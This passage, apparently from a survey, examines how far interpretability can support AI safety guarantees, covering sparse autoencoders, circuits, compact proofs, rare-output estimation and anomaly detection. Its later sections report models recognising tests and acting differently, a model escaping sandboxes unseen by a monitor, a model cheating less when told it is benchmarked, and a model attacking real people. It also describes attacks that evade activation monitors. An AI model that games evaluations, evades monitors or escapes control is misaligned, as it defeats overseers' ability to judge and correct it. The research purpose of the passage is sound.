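Researchers can build a stand-in from a sparse autoencoder by replacing an activation h with the autoencoder's reconstruction Dz and running the rest of the network. Sharkey and colleagues collect measurements of how much this worsens performance. When researchers inserted an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million items into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation. In the much smaller GPT-2, reconstructions lowered performance by 10% if the autoencoder had been trained on data from the task, and by 40% if it had been trained on general text.

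Researchers often report the damage as a percentage of "loss recovered", which can make it look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 when researchers set a layer's activations to zero and to 2.4 when they use the reconstruction instead. The reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss, yet the probability the model typically gives the correct token falls from e^(−2.0) to e^(−2.4), or from 13.5% to 9.1%. The percentage is high mainly because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much.

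The error also has structure. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a linear formula can predict much of its direction and size from the original activation. The error therefore can't safely be treated as random noise, because it could contain something the network uses. Larger dictionaries shrink the error, but at the extreme they would have one item for every data point and would reproduce the activations without explaining them.

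### Sparse features on shifted data

If sparse features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should help a classifier classify unfamiliar data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property of the input from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Some probes used the raw activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B, and others used a small set of sparse-autoencoder features.

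On ordinary test data, someone choosing the best probe for each task would have picked one using sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks. Having that option slightly lowered average performance, because the probe that did best on the data used for choosing was not always best on the final test. Eight tasks also had shifted test data, with some of the text translated into another language, for example, or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression on the raw activations generally worked better under these changes than probes using the sparse features.

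One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One feature was automatically labeled as identifying mentions of living rooms, a concept that seems like it should survive translation. Another feature in the same probe related to materials for scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues removed such irrelevant features until only the most relevant of eight remained. This raised the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by 0.024. On a task about logical entailment, the gain was 0.052. Irrelevant features therefore seem to cause some of the trouble. Another possible cause is that the relevant features stop responding when the inputs change, regardless of how they are labeled.

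The data used to train the autoencoder also matter. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The paper also explains why more data of the same kind may not help. If every doctor in a dataset is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that fires for all of them could represent either doctors or men. Finding out which requires examples of female doctors or of men in other jobs.

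### High scores for random networks

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how easy its features are to interpret. In one automated test, a language model writes a short explanation of a feature from passages that activate it. A language model then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge which markings are right. A feature scores high if its explanation helps the model judge accurately.

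This test can give high scores even if the network has learned nothing, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the random models and the originals, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random and original models had similar scores. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

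A random network knows nothing about language, but its inputs are already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most text. Suppose that the input is x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse z and only changes the directions. An autoencoder can then find features of the text in the activations even though the network did nothing useful with them. In one randomized model, for example, a feature responded to "Stark" in the names of a town, a company and the superhero Tony Stark.

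Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. This spread increased in the later layers of trained models, while most features of the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders found something more abstract in the trained models, but the usual score did not reflect it. The test can work in small models. Bricken and colleagues had found that it distinguished random from trained one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for small random models.

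Researchers can also randomize the autoencoder instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well while missing most of the features, including the rare ones that matter most in a search for unusual behavior.

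Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the activations of real language models and compared them with baselines that had partly random components.

| Measure | Partly random baselines | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

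One baseline fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another fixed the patterns that activate each feature. A third let the directions change as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Even under that rule, a direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that was perpendicular to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The comparison shows that these scores hardly fall when the directions are substantially wrong, so a high score is poor evidence that the directions are right. It doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because the third baseline leaves room for learning too.

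### Many circuits for one behavior

More than one stand-in can match a network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) examined networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time when run alone, with the rest of the network deleted. Each interpretation of a circuit assigns a logical operation to each of its neurons, and on average 535.8 different interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations. Together, the 85 circuits have 45,543 possible explanations, even though the network computes a very simple function.

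Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has several algorithms, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To test whether certain neurons hold an intermediate value such as "A or B", researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They save those neurons' activations from a run on one input and insert them into a run on another. If the proposed location is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's would if that value were changed. Searching for just two algorithms, they found 159 locations that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

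As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and requiring the simplest circuit did not solve this problem.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise. Training a network on more tasks constrains it more, and networks trained on several logical operations at once, up to four, did have fewer explanations. But the ambiguity remained with realistic data. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

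Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether their methods keep finding the same one. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of how stable discovered circuits are, reviews evidence that the methods often don't. It reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit.

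How much it matters that more than one circuit is valid depends on the claim. If every valid circuit contains a certain neuron, deleting that neuron always breaks the behavior, so researchers can say the network needs it. They can also use any circuit that predicts the network's outputs well to make predictions. But if they say the network works by one particular circuit, they need a reason to reject the others.

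### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The most ambitious stand-ins so far replace parts of every layer of a language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic used to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It keeps the model's attention heads but replaces its ordinary layers of neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce what the neurons output instead of reconstructing its own input. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

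ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k and each W says what those features contribute to layer ℓ.

The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the small model's replacements only on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. On these tokens, the best *replacement model* had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test excluded easy cases. It also excluded the original's mistakes, so the 50% does not show how well the replacement reproduces them.

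Small errors can add up quickly in such a model, because each layer receives the slightly wrong results of the layers before it. If each of the 17 replaced layers independently had a 4% chance of making a prediction wrong, only about half of the predictions would remain correct.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. It adds back each layer's reconstruction error, which preserves the neurons' original outputs, as Goodfire explains in its replication of the method. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The local model's output then matches the original model's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right. The outputs would match with any transcoder, even a random one, because adding the error y − ŷ to the reconstruction ŷ always gives the original output y.

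A stand-in corrected to match a network at one input can still be wrong when that input changes. Suppose a network computes x² and its stand-in computes 2x. At x = 3 the stand-in gives 6, so adding a correction of 3 makes it match the network exactly. At x = 4, however, the network gives 16 and the corrected stand-in, 2x + 3, gives 11. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar comparison with a Taylor approximation, and they use *mechanistic faithfulness* to mean how well the two models' responses to such changes agree. They tested this by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the stand-in's predictions. The results generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

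From the local model they draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how features contributed to a particular output. An edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = a_s × w_(s→t),

where a_s is how active the first feature is and w is the weight between them. Adding up the edges that lead into a feature gives its total input. In one example, the small model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to "DAG".

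The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth, which reduces the amount of behavior explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the published diagrams simplify it further.

Reconstruction errors appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have no incoming edges. If an important path starts at one, the graph does not show what caused it. Because attention is frozen, the graph also does not show why the model moved information between words, only what it moved. In the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that its main effect was on the attention patterns.

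A transcoder can also skip steps. Suppose that feature A in the network causes B, and B causes the output. Because a transcoder's features can write to all later layers, it could reproduce the output by connecting A directly to the output. The training penalty on active features may even encourage this, because the shortcut uses fewer of them. The two models would agree on ordinary prompts, but suppressing B would change the original network's output, and the stand-in has no matching feature to suppress.

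### The proxy-fidelity problem

The survey by Barez and colleagues treats such cases as one open problem, which it calls the *proxy-fidelity problem*: how to know whether a mechanism found in a stand-in, or proxy, also exists in the original. In the survey's example, researchers search a proxy for circuits that carry out deception. If they find none, they can report only that they found none in the proxy, because the original may still contain one.

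Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions both to test proxies and to train better ones. This would improve on matching outputs alone, but the XOR results are a reason for caution, since 159 different locations passed such a test perfectly. Interventions used to train a proxy would also be less informative as tests of it, so researchers would have to hold others back for testing.

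The survey also proposes looking for a mathematical bound on how much a proxy's internal computation can differ from the original's, given how well the proxy reconstructs the activations. Such a bound would be very useful, but it would have to account for how later layers use the part the proxy gets wrong, because low-variance parts of the activations can still be relevant.

### Four checks for a stand-in

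Each of these checks can fail while the others succeed, and each failure undermines a different claim:

- *Random baseline.* Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, and with a partly random dictionary. If the score hardly falls, it is not evidence that the stand-in has captured anything the network learned. The stand-in could still be good, but someone would need a different measure to show it.
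- *Shifted inputs.* Compare individual predictions on the kind of input where the conclusion will be used, including inputs that the original gets wrong. If agreement falls, the stand-in may still be useful on familiar inputs, but its successes and failures elsewhere do not predict the network's.
- *Interventions.* Make the same internal change in both models. If their outputs respond differently, the stand-in does not work the way the network does, at least in that part. It may still predict what the network does when nobody interferes.
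- *Size of the unexplained remainder.* Delete the remainder, as in the elimination test described earlier, and measure how much the behavior of interest changes. A large change means that an important cause may lie in the part nobody has described.

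## Moving from typical behavior to safety guarantees

A stand-in model can agree with a network on almost every input and still be wrong about the few that matter for safety. Suppose a chatbot complies with one harmful request in 10,000, and someone models it as refusing them all. The model is right about 99.99% of these requests, so its faithfulness score would be nearly perfect if the score were based on agreement, even though the model is wrong about every case in which the chatbot does harm.

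Most faithfulness scores are averages like this one, as are most predictions in deep learning theory. A worst-case claim needs a limit on the description's error at every input in the stated set. Let f(x) measure how close the network comes to complying with request x, where the network complies if f(x) is at least 1, and let g(x) be the description's prediction of f(x). If g never exceeds 0.8 and the two never differ by more than 0.1, then f never exceeds 0.9, so the network never complies. If 0.1 is only their average difference, f could be well above 1 for some requests. The ε that Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools to supply would be such a limit.

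### What clean tests can rule out

Without a limit on the error, developers can test the network itself. If it fails on a random input with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
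|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the tests cannot show that it is. A network that fails once in 100,000 uses would fail about ten times a day if it were used a million times a day, and 10,000 tests would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as real use, which is false when attackers choose the inputs, and running more random tests does not fix this. A prompt that would come up by chance once in a trillion requests hardly affects the failure rate on random inputs, but someone who finds it can use it every time and share it.

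Looking inside the network doesn't automatically solve the problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) counts interpretability as a kind of testing when its conclusions come mainly from observed examples, and contrasts testing with formal verification and mathematical proof. By that definition, most evidence that stand-in models are faithful comes from testing. Researchers have tried to go beyond testing by proving bounds, estimating the probabilities of events too rare to sample, and watching for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way.

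### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer attention-only transformers to output the largest number in a short list. The networks learned to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Running such a network on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and four per list there are already 16.8 million lists. A *compact proof* uses the explanation of how the network works to cover many lists with one calculation.

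A simplified version shows how this works. Let a be the share of attention that goes to the largest number, and suppose someone has checked two facts about the weights:

- Attending only to the largest number would put the right answer at least 5 points ahead of any other.
- Attending only to some other number would put a wrong answer at most 10 points ahead.

The right answer's lead is then at least

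5a − 10(1 − a).

If the largest number's attention score is at least 3 higher than each of the other three, a is at least 0.87 and the lead is at least 3. This proves that the network is right on every such list, without running it on any of them. If that margin is only 0.5, a could be as low as 0.35, and the formula allows a lead of −4.7. The proof has to count those lists as errors, even though the network may get them right.

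*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses methods for judging explanations of networks, describes the general scheme. A *verifier* program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. A poor explanation makes the bound weak or slow to compute, but the bound is still true, because the program relies on nothing it hasn't checked against the weights. This is a big advantage over a faithfulness score, which can be high even when the explanation is wrong.

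Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves parts of the weights unexplained, and a proof has to allow for the most harmful way those parts could combine. If this allowance doubles at each step of a calculation, it grows from 0.01 to more than 10 in ten steps. The actual errors probably largely cancel, but the proof cannot rely on that.

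Later work extended the method to other small networks. Late in 2024, Yip and colleagues studied the ordinary layer of neurons in a network that does clock arithmetic with the Pizza algorithm. They imagined infinitely many neurons, which turned a sum over neurons into an integral they could solve. They then treated the real layer as an approximation to that integral. An infinite-width idealization can therefore contribute to a guarantee about a finite network, if someone bounds the difference between the two. Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful bound.

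These are still small networks with exactly defined tasks. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, so a proof about a chatbot would first need a formal substitute for one. A proven accuracy of 95% also only guarantees average performance. The network could still fail on up to 5% of inputs, and an attacker would look for those. A worst-case guarantee, which covers every input, would require a bound of 100%.

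### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid the compounding errors by settling for guarantees about the typical case. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, studied one version of this idea by trying to estimate the probability that a language model outputs a particular token when that probability is too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

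The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, simple input distributions in which each token is independent of the others, and target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Finding the true probabilities took more than four billion runs of each model, which would be far too expensive with a large model.

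Some of their methods fit a simple model to the network's activations or output scores. The simplest one measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, fits a Gaussian distribution to this shortfall, and calculates how often it should reach zero. If the average shortfall is 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations below the average, and the probability of a shortfall that low is about 0.0000003. The method can give this estimate even though a sample of 65,000 runs would almost certainly contain no run in which the shortfall reaches zero.

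A Gaussian can fit nearly all the data well and still give a badly wrong estimate, because the estimate depends on the far tail, where there are no data to check the fit. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, the true probability is nearly ten times the estimate. Rare inputs can also cause large errors. If one input in a million contains a phrase that raises the target's score by 20 points, those inputs alone make the output more than three times as likely as estimated, and there is only about a 6% chance that the sample contains the phrase even once.

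Another method splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Researchers can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,000 runs yield about four billion artificial activations. This reaches much rarer outputs, but only if the parts are close to independent.

Wu and Hilton compared these methods with *importance sampling*, which chooses inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that choice. For example, suppose the output requires three particular tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so its true probability is one in a billion. If a researcher raises each token's probability to one half, the output appears in an eighth of the runs. Weighting each appearance by (0.001/0.5)³, or eight billionths, brings the average back to one in a billion.

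In these tests, importance sampling gave the best estimates, but a simplified model of the activations also did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, which may be impossible if they contain something like a secret password, but a model of the activations could in principle reveal the danger without such an example. The center has since worked on the more basic goal of estimating a network's average behavior from its weights at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation.

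A low enough probability would amount to a guarantee. If the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts mentioned earlier are all equally likely and the probability of a bad output is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then no such prompt produces one. The tests only covered probabilities down to one in a billion, and their estimates had no proven error bounds, so they fall far short of supporting this argument.

### Flagging behavior that the usual explanation does not cover

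In 2022, Paul Christiano, also at the Alignment Research Center, proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which tries to catch failures as they happen. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and report whether it is safe. On a set of trusted examples, it reports "safe" because the diamond is there. Later it gives the same report because someone has put a photograph in front of the camera. The output looks normal, but the explanation that covered the trusted examples no longer accounts for it, so the detector should raise an alarm even if nobody predicted the trick with the photograph.

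Researchers don't have explanations of that quality for language models, so most experiments replace them with statistics. A common detector records activations h on trusted inputs, calculates their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, and gives each new input the score

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose two activations have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input on which both equal 2 scores about 4. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the score is 80, although neither value alone is unusual. The score rises because the activations break their usual correlation, which is a rough proxy for the network reaching its answer in a different way.

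In 2025, Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on "quirky" language models, which had learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice but to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The detectors were given only trusted examples and had to flag the others. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

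Detection gets worse under deliberate attack. In late 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model give a harmful answer while its activations looked ordinary. Their attacks often reduced the share of harmful cases caught by activation-based harmfulness classifiers from 100% to zero, and the model still complied about 90% of the time. The attacks also evaded detectors of unusual activations.

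An alarm also doesn't distinguish what is new from what is dangerous. A harmless question about an unfamiliar subject may produce unusual activations, while a chatbot may explain how to make a poison with the same mechanism it uses for a cake recipe. Even a perfect detector would miss the second case unless the trusted explanation included why the chatbot judged the request acceptable.

### When a network behaves differently under test

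All of these methods base their description of what is normal on a sample of inputs, which in safety research are often tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, real use is out of distribution for any description built from test data, even if the requests are otherwise the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehavior are weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives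 several of the institute's results:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier figure was about 6 minutes.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do), 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

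The last figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute was testing an early version with its safeguards turned off.

A model can think about being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a stricter measure from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether these choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much, so nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

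In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Testing Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating on the same task by a factor of about five. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment chosen because the line seemed likely to matter there.

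Evaluators have already had to weaken their conclusions because models may recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way, according to a passage from Anthropic's documentation that Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov s shortform*. UK AISI found that two other Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized the tests.

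The same doubt does not excuse bad behavior in a test. During a UK AISI exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes sense because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do real damage.

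### What developers now conclude

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and partial tools have become more urgent. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly, and tools for finding out why a model misbehaved.

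Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic bases some production monitors on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. A monitor is worth running if it catches some problems that other safeguards miss, whereas a primary defense has to catch nearly all problems, including those that attackers design to evade it.

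Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that reverse-engineering a model until one can say "for sure there's no deception there" is a narrow way for interpretability to help. The team now picks tasks on which it can measure whether a tool is useful. This has made it more selective about sparse autoencoders. It finds them good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worse than simpler methods for detecting a concept researchers already have in mind.

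### The case for partial evidence

Nanda's favorite example of a simple tool being useful comes from Anthropic's alignment evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluations found no misaligned behavior, apparently because the model recognized them as tests. Researchers computed a direction for being tested by comparing prompts about tests with prompts about real users, much as others had done for refusal, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so they became informative again. The direction is at best a crude description of evaluation awareness, but it was accurate enough to show that the original perfect score was unreliable.

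This suggests that imperfect tools are well suited to refuting worst-case claims, because one confirmed failure is enough, even if the tool misses most others. Supporting such a claim is much harder, because a single missed failure would make it false. Barez and colleagues accordingly list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

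A clean audit is still some evidence that a model is safe, and its strength depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an audit would find such a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 4%. But if the model can distinguish audits from ordinary use, and the audit would find the flaw only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. A developer who doesn't know which detection rate applies can't say how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw.

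Everyday monitoring works similarly. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude, after each of its responses, to judge whether the conversation is potentially harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and Claude flags 78% of harmful conversations, a flag raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 7%. That is too low to justify banning a user but high enough to justify a closer look. Since June 2026, the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

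Adding another monitor can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 22% of harmful conversations would together miss about 5% if their mistakes were independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same conversations. Attackers make shared misses more likely by looking for inputs that get past both monitors. So does any change in the monitored model that affects several monitors at once, such as a growing ability to reason without writing anything down. To justify the 5% figure, a developer would have to run both monitors on the same attacks and count how many get past both.

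## Stating a claim and where it stops being valid

Suppose researchers add a direction to a chatbot's activations and the chatbot refuses more often. They could write that adding the direction increased refusals on the 200 prompts they tested, or that the direction controls refusal. Readers who see only the second claim may expect the direction to work on untested prompts, or assume that nothing else in the network affects refusal.

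### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues match the wording of a claim to its evidence using a ladder of three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. In their refusal example, introduced earlier, h is an activation and y records whether the chatbot refuses.

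- *Association.* Does h predict refusal? Researchers run the chatbot on many prompts and check whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still play no part in refusing, because an earlier layer could cause both the activation and the refusal.
- *Intervention.* Does changing h change refusal? Researchers set h to a chosen value h̃ and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that they imposed the value. A difference shows that this change affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't identify the mechanism or show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training).
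- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt that got a harmful answer, what change to h would have made the chatbot refuse? The answer applies to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

An average effect can hide what happened on individual prompts. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests before an intervention and 60 after it. The same increase could come from 10 requests switching from compliance to refusal, or from 30 switching to refusal and 20 switching to compliance. In the second case, the intervention made the chatbot comply with 20 harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

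Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on interventions alone. They imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in". Researchers can copy that activation into layer 5 and run the rest of the network, but Joshi and colleagues say that to support the counterfactual claim, researchers also need to work out what else determined the original answer and hold it fixed.

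This seems too strict for a question about specific numbers. Someone who has the weights, the prompt and the random seed has everything that determined the output, so they can rerun the model with one activation changed to get the answer. Joshi and colleagues themselves call it an open question when this procedure answers a counterfactual question. Their warning is more convincing when the question is about a concept. "Would the chatbot have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which activations count as recognizing harm, and different choices could lead to different outputs.

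### What the evidence leaves undecided

An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer a question if someone could compute it exactly. If the question is whether a direction affects refusal, the estimand could be the average change in the refusal rate on a stated set of prompts when researchers add the direction at a stated strength. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts refusal from the activations is a different estimand, and high accuracy would not show whether the direction affects refusal.

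An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a nearby magnet. Pushing a chatbot's activations along any of the eleven refusal directions discussed earlier raised refusals in nearly the same way, so an experiment that measures only that effect leaves all eleven in one equivalence class.

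A claim can be the right kind for the evidence and still be too specific. If inserting the activations of a few attention heads makes a chatbot refuse, those heads are enough to produce a refusal in that setting. Calling them "the refusal circuit" also implies that no other group of heads would have done the same, which this result doesn't show.

Dictionaries of features have this problem in a form that is easy to write down. If an autoencoder reconstructs an activation as Dz, then for any invertible matrix A,

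Dz = (DA)(A⁻¹z).

For any invertible matrix A, the dictionary DA with activities A⁻¹z gives the same reconstruction as D with activities z, so we cannot tell from a low reconstruction error which dictionary is right. Penalizing active features rules out many of these alternatives, but not necessarily all. Joshi and colleagues point to theorems that guarantee a unique answer, apart from the order and scale of the features, if the data vary enough. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, the theorems do not guarantee that the two will be separated.

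This ambiguity matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose the network's features are z₁ and z₂, but a researcher finds u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂. A linear classifier works equally well with either pair, because every weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ is also a weighted sum of u and v. But raising u by 2 while leaving v alone raises both z₁ and z₂ by 1, so an edit meant to change one fact would change two. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for the least precision in classification, more in steering, where finding the right group of dimensions may be enough, and the most in editing knowledge.

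### How researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how well researchers' wording matches their methods. They assigned each claim's method and wording separately to a rung of the causal ladder. Wording such as "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

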